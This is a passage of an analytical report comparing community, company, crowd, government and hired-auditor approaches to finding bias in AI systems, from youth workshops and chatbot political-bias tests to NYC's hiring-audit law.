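Teenagers use AI heavily but almost never take part in testing it. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, ran two-hour workshops with 17 people aged 13 to 17 in a US East Coast city. The teenagers tried to get an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions to produce something they thought was wrong, disagreed with or considered potentially harmful.

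The girls drew on knowledge that an adult auditor would be unlikely to have. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated picture were not recognisable. Another, who knew a lot about sharks, spotted the wrong species. Two girls at separate tables tried the phrase "brain rot", one of them because only people her age used it. One participant asked for a picture of a transgender woman, expecting stereotypes, but found a different bias because the woman in the picture looked "aryan" to her.

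After the first round, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, then held a second round about half as long.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| Share of prompts on controversial topics | 28.9% | 14.1% |
| Share of prompts that checked a fact | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Share of identified problems that were harmful bias | 34.5% | 69.7% |
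| Share of identified problems that were misinformation | 40.0% | 22.7% |

Solyst and colleagues treat the shift towards identity as a sign that the teenagers had begun to see AI as social as well as technical. They may be right, but some of the later prompts, such as "why are African countries", look like variations on examples from the lesson, which included image results for "secretary", mostly white women, and search suggestions for "why are asian". The study had no control group, so the lesson's effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. Most participants also had some background in computing, because the researchers recruited partly through after-school science programmes.

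The size of the shift matters more for ownership than its exact cause. If 15 minutes of teaching can change what testers look for this much, whoever writes the lesson has a large share of control over the audit's scope. The teenagers also did less fact-checking after the lesson. A company that preferred reports of errors such as misdrawn sharks to reports of racism could choose training examples that encourage them, without having to reject any reports.

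In the last part of the workshop, the teenagers used a tool that showed the results of two prompts side by side. Two girls who hadn't looked for social bias in either round now did so. One of them compared an African American person "in the neighborhood" with a white American person, and worried that children would grow up thinking that some groups have better houses. Another participant compared "soccer player" with "ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. A boy asked for pictures of a genius and a "dumb person" and got white men for both. He thought the larger problem was that the software had drawn a dumb person at all. His objection resembles the refusals that participants in the queer workshop wanted, which can't be scored with a bounty's rubric.

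The researchers agreed with the teenagers in all 32 cases where the teenagers recorded that they had broken a system. This shows the reports were sensible, but not that they were new, since no experts tested the same systems. Most of the teenagers thought the reports should go to the companies that made the AI, because those companies could fix it. One was less hopeful and said companies "just want money".

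### A result that looked right

In late 2025, Rezk and colleagues held three workshops on search rankings with 21 people recruited through posters and mailing lists at a university in Glasgow. Each person received £40 for a two-and-a-half-hour session. Participants searched a copy of Wikipedia with two systems, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to infer what the searcher meant.

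For the query "famous doctor", the keyword system scored 0.09 on a standard measure of relevance that runs from 0 to 1, while the neural system scored 1. Participants also preferred the neural system, but they noticed how alike the doctors were. One note read, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." The measure misses this because it rates only whether each result suits the query, and a list of dead European men can suit "famous doctor" perfectly well.

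Rezk and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that participatory audits reveal harms that conventional ones miss. Search specialists already have fairness measures that calculate how much exposure each group receives, and one of these might have detected the same skew, but the researchers report only relevance scores for the query. They also began by showing participants a search for "chemist" that returned few women and little ethnic diversity, so the participants had some idea of what to look for.

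Participants' comments on causes and remedies are more distinctive. They wanted to know where the articles came from, how the system ranked them, and how to report a bad result. When the researchers gave them filters and a button that balanced the results automatically, one participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The participants had worked out from using the system that some of its faults lay in the underlying collection, which no one can inspect through a search box.

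At the end of the workshops, the researchers tested whether participants would notice a manipulated search result. They took a biography that normally ranked 17th for the query "Tylenol", the painkiller, and inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into its title and summary, which moved it into the neural system's top five. They showed participants only those five results to make the odd one easier to spot, but the participants accepted the list as genuine until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. The participants had come to trust the system after it did well earlier.

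This is a serious warning for audits by users, because users will usually already trust a system that works well most of the time before they test it. The evidence of a miss is also unusually good, since the researchers knew the right answer in advance. It is unclear whether experts would have done better, as none took the same test, and the planted result was a manipulation, not a bias against any group. Even so, the workshops suggest that audit organisers should tell lay auditors to distrust results that look right, and perhaps plant a few errors to check that they do. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* similarly reports that people without AI expertise in a related project offered unexpected insights but needed considerable support to give useful feedback.

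### Judging how serious a harm is

An audit involves both finding problems and judging how serious they are. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked whether ordinary people can judge seriousness. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each up to three of 13 descriptions of AI systems that a government might use. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be, said who might suffer and chose which group the developers should protect first.

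Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, called "community auditors" in the paper's subtitle, were stand-ins who might have no personal stake in the systems. Nobody tested any software, so the study measured how people reason about possible harms, not whether they can detect real ones.

The researchers gave each system a severity code from 1 to 5 and compared the codes with the participants' ratings. Ratings rose with severity, and Jackson and colleagues take this as evidence that lay people can tell high-risk systems from low-risk ones. The paper gives average ratings for 12 of the systems, including these seven:

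| System | Researchers' severity code | Participants' average risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Evaluating educational content | 1 | 4.00 |
| Finding sex differences in opioid side effects | 5 | 4.00 |
| Allocating housing programmes | 5 | 3.86 |
| Monitoring urban air quality | 4 | 3.61 |
| Monitoring student performance | 2 | 3.22 |
| Managing renewable energy production | 2 | 3.13 |

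The relationship is real but weak. Each extra point of severity went with an increase of only 0.14 in the rating, so the full range from 1 to 5 corresponds to little more than half a point. The clearest exception is the system for evaluating teaching materials. The researchers thought it unlikely to cause direct harm, but participants rated it above the housing system, which can affect whether someone has a home. Participants may have misjudged it or worried about what schools would stop teaching.

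The comparison can't show which explanation is right because the "expert" codes came from the research team. The results on who might suffer have the same problem. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group from the researchers' list for that system, and on average they named about half of the groups listed. They were good at recognising risks to people of particular races or national origins, but mentioned gender only half the time when it was on the list, age 43% of the time and parents 29%.

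Participants also named groups that were on none of the researchers' lists, including some defined by sexual orientation and gender identity. Jackson and colleagues count these answers as false positives, though they allow that some may reflect a broader social awareness. But a housing system could plausibly disadvantage a same-sex couple or a transgender applicant. If lay people know about harms that experts don't, scoring their answers against the experts' list will count those discoveries as mistakes. The study is therefore better at showing what participants missed than what they added.

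Participants didn't reliably give priority to the harms they noticed. They named veterans and parents relatively more often when asked whom a system might harm than when asked whom developers should protect first, while they named poorer people relatively more often when asked whom to protect first. The differences are modest, and the questions partly explain them. A participant could name many groups as at risk but had to pick the most important one to protect, so participants may have had to leave out groups they also cared about.

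No demographic characteristic clearly predicted how risky participants thought the systems were. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that public consultations should focus more on good discussion than on demographic representation. If they are right, that would weaken the case for giving affected groups special control. But the study was too small to rule out sizeable differences, and Kumar and colleagues found clear differences in a study with more than 150 times as many people. The tasks also differed. People who agree that a mistake in an immigration system would be terrible may still disagree about whether a particular comment is insulting.

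Wording affected the answers, too. Nine in ten participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but nearly half also agreed that an algorithm should stick to its main goals without considering people's needs. An auditor who relied on only one of these questions would get a very different idea of what the public wants depending on which one it was.

### What a paid crowd wants checked

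Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study than Jackson's, on a much less familiar set of harms. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, they looked for bias in everyday decisions that an AI agent might make for someone. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write scenarios, each with two reasonable options, based on activities from a government survey of how Americans spend their time. The model then played 20 invented characters from each of several groups, which differed in race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose an option for every character.

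The researchers counted a scenario as a case of bias if the groups' choices differed by more than chance would normally produce, and they found 506 cases. All 20 non-binary characters made their own name tag for an event instead of taking a printed one. Only a quarter of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters tended to prefer informal arrangements, such as texting a childcare provider instead of booking through its website. An agent that acted on this assumption for a real user could leave that person with fewer records to support a later complaint or refund request.

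The total of 506 doesn't show how common such bias is, because the software could replace a scenario up to three times if it produced no difference between groups. With 804 combinations of activity and identity, a 5% threshold and up to four tries at each, chance alone could have produced as many as 150 cases. But when the researchers re-ran 306 of the cases on two other companies' models, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 90% of the time, so most of the patterns are probably real.

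On Prolific, 500 American adults compared pairs of these 306 cases and chose the one in each pair that more urgently needed a review for bias, making 8,010 choices in all. When different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Patterns emerged only when the researchers combined all the choices into a ranking. In that ranking, 70 cases were clearly higher or lower than average, compared with about 17 if the choices had been random.

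The size of the gap between groups made almost no difference to how participants ranked cases about race or gender, and only a moderate difference for cases about politics. Legal tests such as the four-fifths rule, by contrast, depend entirely on the size of a gap. Participants gave more weight to high stakes, and to cases in which every character in a group had chosen the same thing, which suggested a stereotype. They also favoured situations that affect many people. One participant preferred a case about meals to one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

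That reasoning is sensible for a single choice, but as a rule it disadvantages small groups, just as Twitter's rubric did by giving extra points to harms that affected more users. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority. The name tag case ranked 276th out of 306, although the difference between groups was almost as large as it could be. Some participants found it believable that non-binary people would make their own tags, so they saw little to investigate.

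Participants' own stereotypes could influence what they noticed. When a stranger rang the doorbell in one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren. One participant objected that the AI had made women seem frightened of anyone at the door, while another thought the choice "definitely fits" a woman. In another scenario, male characters called a caregiver more often than female ones. One participant flagged this disparity, but only because it contradicted their stereotype of women as "more attentive to children's needs".

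Of 451 written explanations, 13 accepted a disparity by appealing to a stereotype and nine rejected one because it went against a stereotype. Only the first 199 participants were asked to explain their choices, and 88 of them gave usable explanations. The study shows that people in a crowd can accept a disparity because it matches a stereotype they believe, but not how often this happens.

This isn't evidence against community ownership, because the participants were paid strangers, 54% of them white, judging groups to which most of them didn't belong. Each case appeared in roughly 52 comparisons, so if one participant in a hundred were non-binary, many of the cases about non-binary people would never have reached a non-binary judge. Nobody knows whether such judges would have ranked the name tag case higher. Alexander and colleagues recommend including the communities that the cases portray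 and recording dissenting opinions alongside any ranking.

However, members of a group don't always judge results about it critically. One participant explained a result by writing "us Conservatives are patient". People may be slow to report a stereotype that flatters them, so an audit that relied only on the group's own judgement could miss the flattering stereotypes that Corvi and colleagues count as harms.

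### Audits of systems in use

Crowd workers can rank invented cases for a few dollars, but people who test a real system on behalf of their own group may have to relive bad experiences or reveal private facts. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues object that end-user audits and bounties shift the burden of finding harm onto individuals. Professional auditors do much of the technical work in Eticas's own audits. A 2026 guide announced in the Eticas Foundation's *Latest News* presents six of these audits, conducted in four countries over nearly a decade.

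These audits come much closer than the workshops to what supporters of community ownership have in mind, because they examine real systems with real consequences. However, Eticas ran the audits and wrote the guide, so it is reporting on its own work, as Airbnb does in its Project Lighthouse updates. On its website, the Eticas Foundation uses the language of a campaign, promising "shocking discoveries" from one of the audits. To its credit, Eticas publishes its audit data.

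That audit examined RisCanvi, the tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its scores can affect parole decisions. Eticas calls its work the first adversarial audit of a criminal justice AI system in Europe. An adversarial audit is done without the operator's cooperation. According to the guide, the tool covers 7,713 prisoners. This shows how many people a flaw could affect, but not how often the tool is wrong or whether it is wrong more often for some groups.

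Errors in such a tool are hard to count from records alone. If a high score keeps someone in prison, that person can't prove the score wrong by staying out of trouble. Prisoners and their lawyers can describe what a table of outcomes would omit, such as how officials collected the answers behind a score and whether anyone explained it. But prisoners who feel wronged are probably more willing to be interviewed, so interviews are better for discovering what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

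VioGén, which Eticas has also audited, carries the opposite risk. It assesses the danger to women in Spain who have reported gender-based violence, and the result determines what protection they receive. A score that is too low may leave a woman exposed, and police records will show the mistake only if she reports another attack or is killed. Women who have been assessed may know about failures missing from those records. Here, too, the women an auditor can reach may not be representative, particularly if others have lost faith in the authorities and avoid anything connected with them.

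For face-analysis software, the partner organisation mainly contributed a sample. The guide reports errors in estimating the age of women with Down syndrome. A developer's overall accuracy figure could easily hide these errors, because people with Down syndrome would make up a tiny part of any general collection of photographs. An age error also directly affects what a person pays when an insurer uses the estimate to set a price. To show that the software treats these women unequally, an auditor would need to compare its errors with those for women of the same ages without Down syndrome. The auditor would also need enough volunteers to keep a few unusual photographs from distorting the average.

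The audit of the ride-hailing services Uber, Bolt and Cabify depended on local knowledge in a different way. It found that rides were unavailable 27% of the time in Roma neighbourhoods. Official records leave out some of these neighbourhoods, so an expert working from a city's own map might never have requested a car there. But the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. If rides were unavailable 25% of the time in other districts equally far from the centre, the most likely cause would be a shortage of drivers on the outskirts. If the figure in those districts were 5%, the companies would have much more to explain. Either way, residents would have trouble getting a ride, so the finding could matter to them even if it didn't prove discrimination.

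Eticas has also examined how TikTok and YouTube portray migrants, and audited a partly automated register that the Serbian government uses to decide on welfare benefits. Several of these systems affect people whom a bias bounty would be unlikely to reach. The audits best demonstrate that communities can direct auditors to places and people that standard tests leave out. They are weaker evidence that community audits find more than other kinds, because a different auditor with the same access and contacts might have found as much.

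### Testing the same system three ways

None of these studies compares what a company, a community and a hired auditor find in the same system. IndieLabel's comparison with earlier expert audits comes closest. Twitter's cropping software allows a rougher comparison, since the company, the bounty's entrants and academics each found different problems with it. But the groups worked one after another, and Twitter had asked entrants for harms that its own analysis had missed, so their list was bound to differ from the company's.

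A fair comparison would give all three teams the same system, time and budget. The researchers could plant some known faults, as Rezk and colleagues did, to measure what each team missed. They would also have to run the comparison twice, once with equal access and once with each team's usual access. Otherwise a company might do better only because it can read the code, which a community could also do if the law gave it access.

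The hardest part would be deciding which unplanned findings were valid. Engineers might dismiss a harm they had never heard of, as happened with sexual orientation in Jackson and colleagues' answer key, while the community would be judging its own findings. A mixed panel that didn't know which team had submitted each finding would be fairer, and it could publish its disagreements along with its verdicts.

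## What companies publish when they audit themselves

Nobody has run that three-way test, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared how much detail developers and outsiders publish about the same AI models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers foundation models, which developers train for general use before anyone adapts them to a particular job. It draws on the reports that accompanied 186 model releases and on 248 later sources. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

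The difference is smaller than those averages suggest, and most of it seems to come from developers who published nothing.

### How the scoring worked

For each release, the researchers gathered the developer's technical report, model card, blog posts and press releases. For outside work, they searched for papers and public leaderboards. Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research then scored what they found on seven topics. A topic got 0 if the source reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail that a reader could understand the test and put the result in context. Two volunteers scoring the same item separately gave the same score 85% of the time.

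| Topic | Releases with no evaluation (of 186) | Outside results in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harm | 125 (67%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 121 (65%) | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 109 (59%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 162 |
| Financial cost | 100 (54%) | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 171 (92%) | 0 |

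An outside study that tested several models contributes one result per model. Slightly over half of all outside results concern sensitive content, so the average of 2.64 largely reflects how well outsiders document tests for things like toxic language.

### Testing the comparison

The study sampled developers' reports and outside sources differently. It included model releases even when the developer said nothing about bias, and scored those as zero, but it included outside sources only if they contained an evaluation, so they could hardly score zero. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their automated search, and peer reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. The outsiders' average would fall too if every model they did not evaluate counted as a zero. For example, the study found no outside bias evaluations of models from Baidu, Hugging Face or Ai2.

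Based on the published figures, the 61 releases that said anything about bias scored an average of about 2.1 on that topic, while outside bias evaluations averaged at least 2.8. So roughly two thirds of the gap on bias comes from releases that said nothing about it, and the rest from developers explaining their tests less fully than outside evaluators did.

Developers' later reports support this. Like outside studies, they entered the sample because they contained an evaluation. Release reports alone averaged about 0.56 across the seven topics, so the 0.77 figure seems to include the later reports. If so, the later reports averaged a little over 2, much closer to the outsiders' 2.64. But these reports are less useful because they come late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, when many customers had already chosen the model.

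Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the developer, its country, the type of organisation and the year. Developers still gave less detail than outsiders on six of the seven topics. The result for the seventh, working conditions, was too uncertain to interpret. But the regression used the same zeros, so it can't correct for how sources entered the sample.

The scores also measure only how much a source explains, so a bad test can score well if it is well documented. The pooled analysis that pymetrics' researchers published might have earned a 3, even though pooling hid the adverse impact in individual jobs. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the evaluations were sound, and disclose that some members of their research coalition had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. The study does establish that two thirds of releases gave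 prospective customers no information about bias, which is troubling even if the unpublished tests were good.

### The fall in reporting on bias, and the rebound

Developers' average scores for bias fell in mid-2024 and stayed low for a year.

| Quarter | Releases | Average score for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (first quarter) | 18 | 0.94 |
| Second quarter | 15 | 0.87 |
| Third quarter | 22 | 0.23 |
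| Fourth quarter | 19 | 0.42 |
| Early 2025 (first quarter) | 14 | 0.57 |
| Second quarter | 22 | 0.32 |
| Third quarter | 11 | 1.09 |

The decline that Reuel and colleagues describe is visible within some companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early language models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reports changed in a similar way. The last quarter in the table is an exception, with a higher average than any other quarter of 2024 or 2025.

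I'd be wary of reading much into either movement, because each quarter includes a different mix of developers.

Alibaba's ten releases all scored zero on bias, while Google's 15 averaged 2.0. In a quarter with 11 releases, replacing three from a developer like Alibaba with three from one like Google would raise the average by 0.55, even if no developer changed its habits.

To find out why developers report so little, the researchers interviewed ten people in autumn 2025. Only five worked at for-profit companies; the others were from non-profits, universities and a civil society group. One interviewee, who designs models at an American company, said that bias received reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The designer also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business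 metrics or satisfy a regulation. A university researcher thought companies concentrated on toxic language because it threatens their reputation more directly than bias does.

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews can't show how common such attitudes are. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and their interview guide called for showing charts of the trends before asking what had caused them. The timing also doesn't fit a purely political explanation well. The average had already fallen by the third quarter of 2024, before Donald Trump won that year's presidential election, and it rose in the quarter when he signed an order against "woke AI".

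### What only developers can report

Outsiders can test a released model for stereotypes, but some facts are available only from the developer. Among these facts, Reuel and colleagues list the origin of the training data, the working conditions of the people who label and moderate it, the cost of development and the infrastructure behind the model. Only 15 of the 186 releases included any information about working conditions, and no outside source in the sample supplied the missing information.

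Some of these facts, such as who labelled the training data, matter for bias. Labellers' judgements affect which views and ways of speaking stay in the data, so an auditor who finds that a chatbot treats a dialect as offensive would want to know who they were. Developers can also measure how often a problem occurs in real use, because they hold the records of users' conversations. An outsider has to make up test questions and guess how closely they resemble what people ask.

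### Political bias in chatbots

Companies and outsiders have both tested chatbots for political bias, so their methods can be compared. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe the companies' tests of their own models. In a study reported by Harrison (2025), Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked users how slanted chatbots' answers seemed. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that used questions designed by academic researchers.

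| Test | Who defined bias | What counted as bias | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The company, in its rules for how its models should behave | Dismissing or inflaming the user's views, stating political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than earlier ones |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | The company, using the even-handedness it trains for | Unequal help for opposing requests, missing counterarguments, refusals | Claude models scored 94–95% for even-handedness |
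| Stanford study, May 2025 | Users, by their own perceptions | Answers that seemed politically slanted | Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Journalists, following academic work | Giving only left-leaning or only right-leaning arguments | ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question |

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from an emotional liberal one to an emotional conservative one. It also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard. Its GPT-5 thinking model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotional ones, especially liberal ones.

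OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. Only the company could produce this figure, but it's easy to misread because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned a political question and a tenth of those were biased, the overall rate would still be only 0.01%. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

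Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, also criticized the definition, arguing that what the paper describes differs from the objectivity OpenAI promises. Several of the paper's five measures concern the chatbot's manner, such as whether it echoes an angry user or presents an opinion as its own. A chatbot could improve on these measures by becoming more detached, without changing which facts it mentions. The measure of one-sided coverage comes closest to what most people probably mean by political bias.

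Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained opposing requests on one topic, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican healthcare policies. A Claude model judged whether both requests received equally helpful answers. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, slightly above the two Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

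Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a ranking that its own models didn't top. It also released its questions and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test, whereas OpenAI's post includes only examples and a simplified version of its grading instructions. One weakness of Anthropic's ranking is that only Claude was tested with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Claude's usual prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

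A company that uses its own model as the judge also risks having the judge share the tested model's faults. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two AI graders were consistent with each other, but they could still share a political slant. They differed most over Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request.

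The Washington Post's results look much worse for the companies. Schaul reports that ChatGPT's model gave right-leaning arguments alone only once, while Gemini offered both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, which its makers market as having conservative views, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. A Taiwanese summary, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments alone 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time and never gave right-leaning arguments alone.

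These results don't directly contradict the companies' tests. The Post examined newer models and, more importantly, asked different questions. Anthropic asked a model to help each side and compared the two answers, while the Post asked about an issue and recorded which arguments the model gave. A chatbot could pass Anthropic's main measure but fail the Post's by writing equally good essays for and against gun control on request, yet mentioning only the arguments for it when a user asks an open question. The Post's approach seems more relevant to what chatbots tell undecided users. Anthropic itself found that its best-performing model acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of responses.

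The outside tests have their own problem, because a one-sided answer can still be accurate. If the evidence on a question favours one party's position, an accurate answer will look slanted to many users and may contain more of that party's arguments. The Stanford finding is harder to dismiss as partisan complaint because Democrats saw the slant too, but it still measures how answers seem to people. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. Those people may have influenced its thinking, but OpenAI decided what to measure.

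### When the government defines bias

The United States government now has its own definition of neutrality and can refuse to buy AI models that don't meet it. Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14319*, calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies that find their way into AI models. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, neutrality means that models don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

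This could discourage some of the bias audits that this report has described so far.

The Meltzer Center's *AI Meets DEI* quotes the order's description of DEI, which includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an audit finds that an image generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, and the developer adjusts it to draw more women. The developer would say it had reduced a representational harm, but a federal official might say it had manipulated sexual representation. The order is less of a threat to tests for unequal treatment in hiring or lending, because its description of DEI also includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex.

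The rules for carrying out Trump's order leave most of the testing to vendors. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, tells agencies to request four things from anyone selling a language model: an acceptable use policy, a card summarising the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report problems. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. Anthropic had published a test of this kind a month before the rules came out, and had used the method since before Trump signed the order.

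A vendor could therefore meet the minimum without reporting any bias test. For vendors that want to do more, the memo suggests testing for political slant. It also gives companies a commercial reason to publish tests of political bias, but no comparable reason to publish tests for stereotypes about race or gender. Lawfare criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Technology companies have resisted the stricter versions of these rules. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. 商傳媒 reported that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that the draft's standards were vague and that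 no language model can be perfectly accurate.

The GSA then softened the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the October version had mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. They must also tell the government within seven days of any change that materially increases bias in a model's output.

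The new clause lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. A public body can therefore decide what counts as bias and act on what it finds, two powers that affected communities rarely have. The definition of bias can also change with the administration. Will mentions no duty to publish the government's results, so the public may never learn which models failed or why.

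The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. On 20 October 2026, it issued guidance that gave its buyers standard contract language for enforcing both principles and told them compliance was mandatory. The government's influence may also extend beyond its own purchases. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about such bias.

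### Racial disparities that Facebook kept quiet

Published reports can't show what a company found and decided to keep to itself. Two such cases at Facebook, now Meta, became public because employees talked to journalists or a former employee released documents.

In 2019, Facebook researchers examined new rules for a system that automatically disabled Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, which draws on an NBC News investigation, they found that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who seemed to be white. Two current employees and one former employee said managers then told the researchers to stop studying racial bias in the system.

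Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. The Hill says the company introduced the system despite the finding. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* says that Instagram adopted a modified version of the rules and that the company didn't let its researchers test it. The modified rules may have reduced the disparity, left it unchanged or made it worse.

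Facebook replied that the researchers' method was flawed, Business Insider reported. This could be true, because the researchers had inferred race from people's activity on the platform, and errors in those guesses can create or hide a disparity. A higher rate of disabled accounts also doesn't show by itself that the system treated similar behaviour differently. But a flawed method is a reason to repeat the study with a better one, and Facebook reportedly prevented its staff from doing that. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse shows that a company can measure racial gaps with some care when its managers want to know the answer.

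The other case concerned hate speech. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, took internal documents, and redacted versions reached Congress and the press in 2021. The Washington Post reported, in a story the Press Herald reprinted, that the documents largely confirmed civil rights groups' complaints about which hate speech Facebook left online. Facebook's own research had found that its algorithms disproportionately harmed minorities, but the company didn't tell civil rights leaders. The outside auditors it hired in 2018 for a major study of racial issues on the platform said Facebook hadn't given them the details of this research either.

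That last point weakens the case for relying on hired auditors, who may not know which documents to ask for. In November 2021, the month of the Post's story, the company said it would examine whether its platforms treated users differently by race. MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021) quotes Roy Austin Jr., the company's vice president of civil rights, acknowledging that many people from marginalised communities "feel that their experience on our platforms is different".

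Both cases show that managers can shelve evidence of a racial disparity, but not how often they do. A finding leaks only if someone knows about it, thinks it important and is willing to take a risk. Other companies may have buried worse results, and Facebook may have fixed other problems that nobody thought worth leaking. Leaks also tend to expose companies that employ researchers to look for such problems, since a company that never measured racial disparities has no findings to leak.

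## What happens when the law requires an audit and the company hires the auditor

A company that never measures racial disparities has no results to publish or leak. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was an attempt to take away the option of not measuring them in hiring software. Employers must have an independent auditor check certain tools for bias every year and must publish a summary, but they choose and pay the auditor. These are therefore second-party audits, although much of the writing about the law calls them third-party.

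*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) called this the most developed requirement of its kind in American or European law. It is also the one researchers have studied most closely.

### How Local Law 144 works

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law, sets out the procedure:

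1. The employer works out whether it uses an "automated employment decision tool". The tool must rely on machine learning, statistics or similar methods, and must substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Screening applicants counts, but searching a bank of CVs for people to invite doesn't. The job must be linked to an office in the city.
2. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool selects people, the ratios compare selection rates. If it scores them, they compare "scoring rates", meaning the share of each group that scored above the median.
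3. The auditor normally uses records of the tool's past use. These may come from several employers, as long as the employer relying on the audit contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records, the auditor may use "test data" instead, for which the city sets no requirements. Nobody may guess an applicant's race or sex.
4. The employer posts a summary on its website, with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.
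5. The employer tells candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

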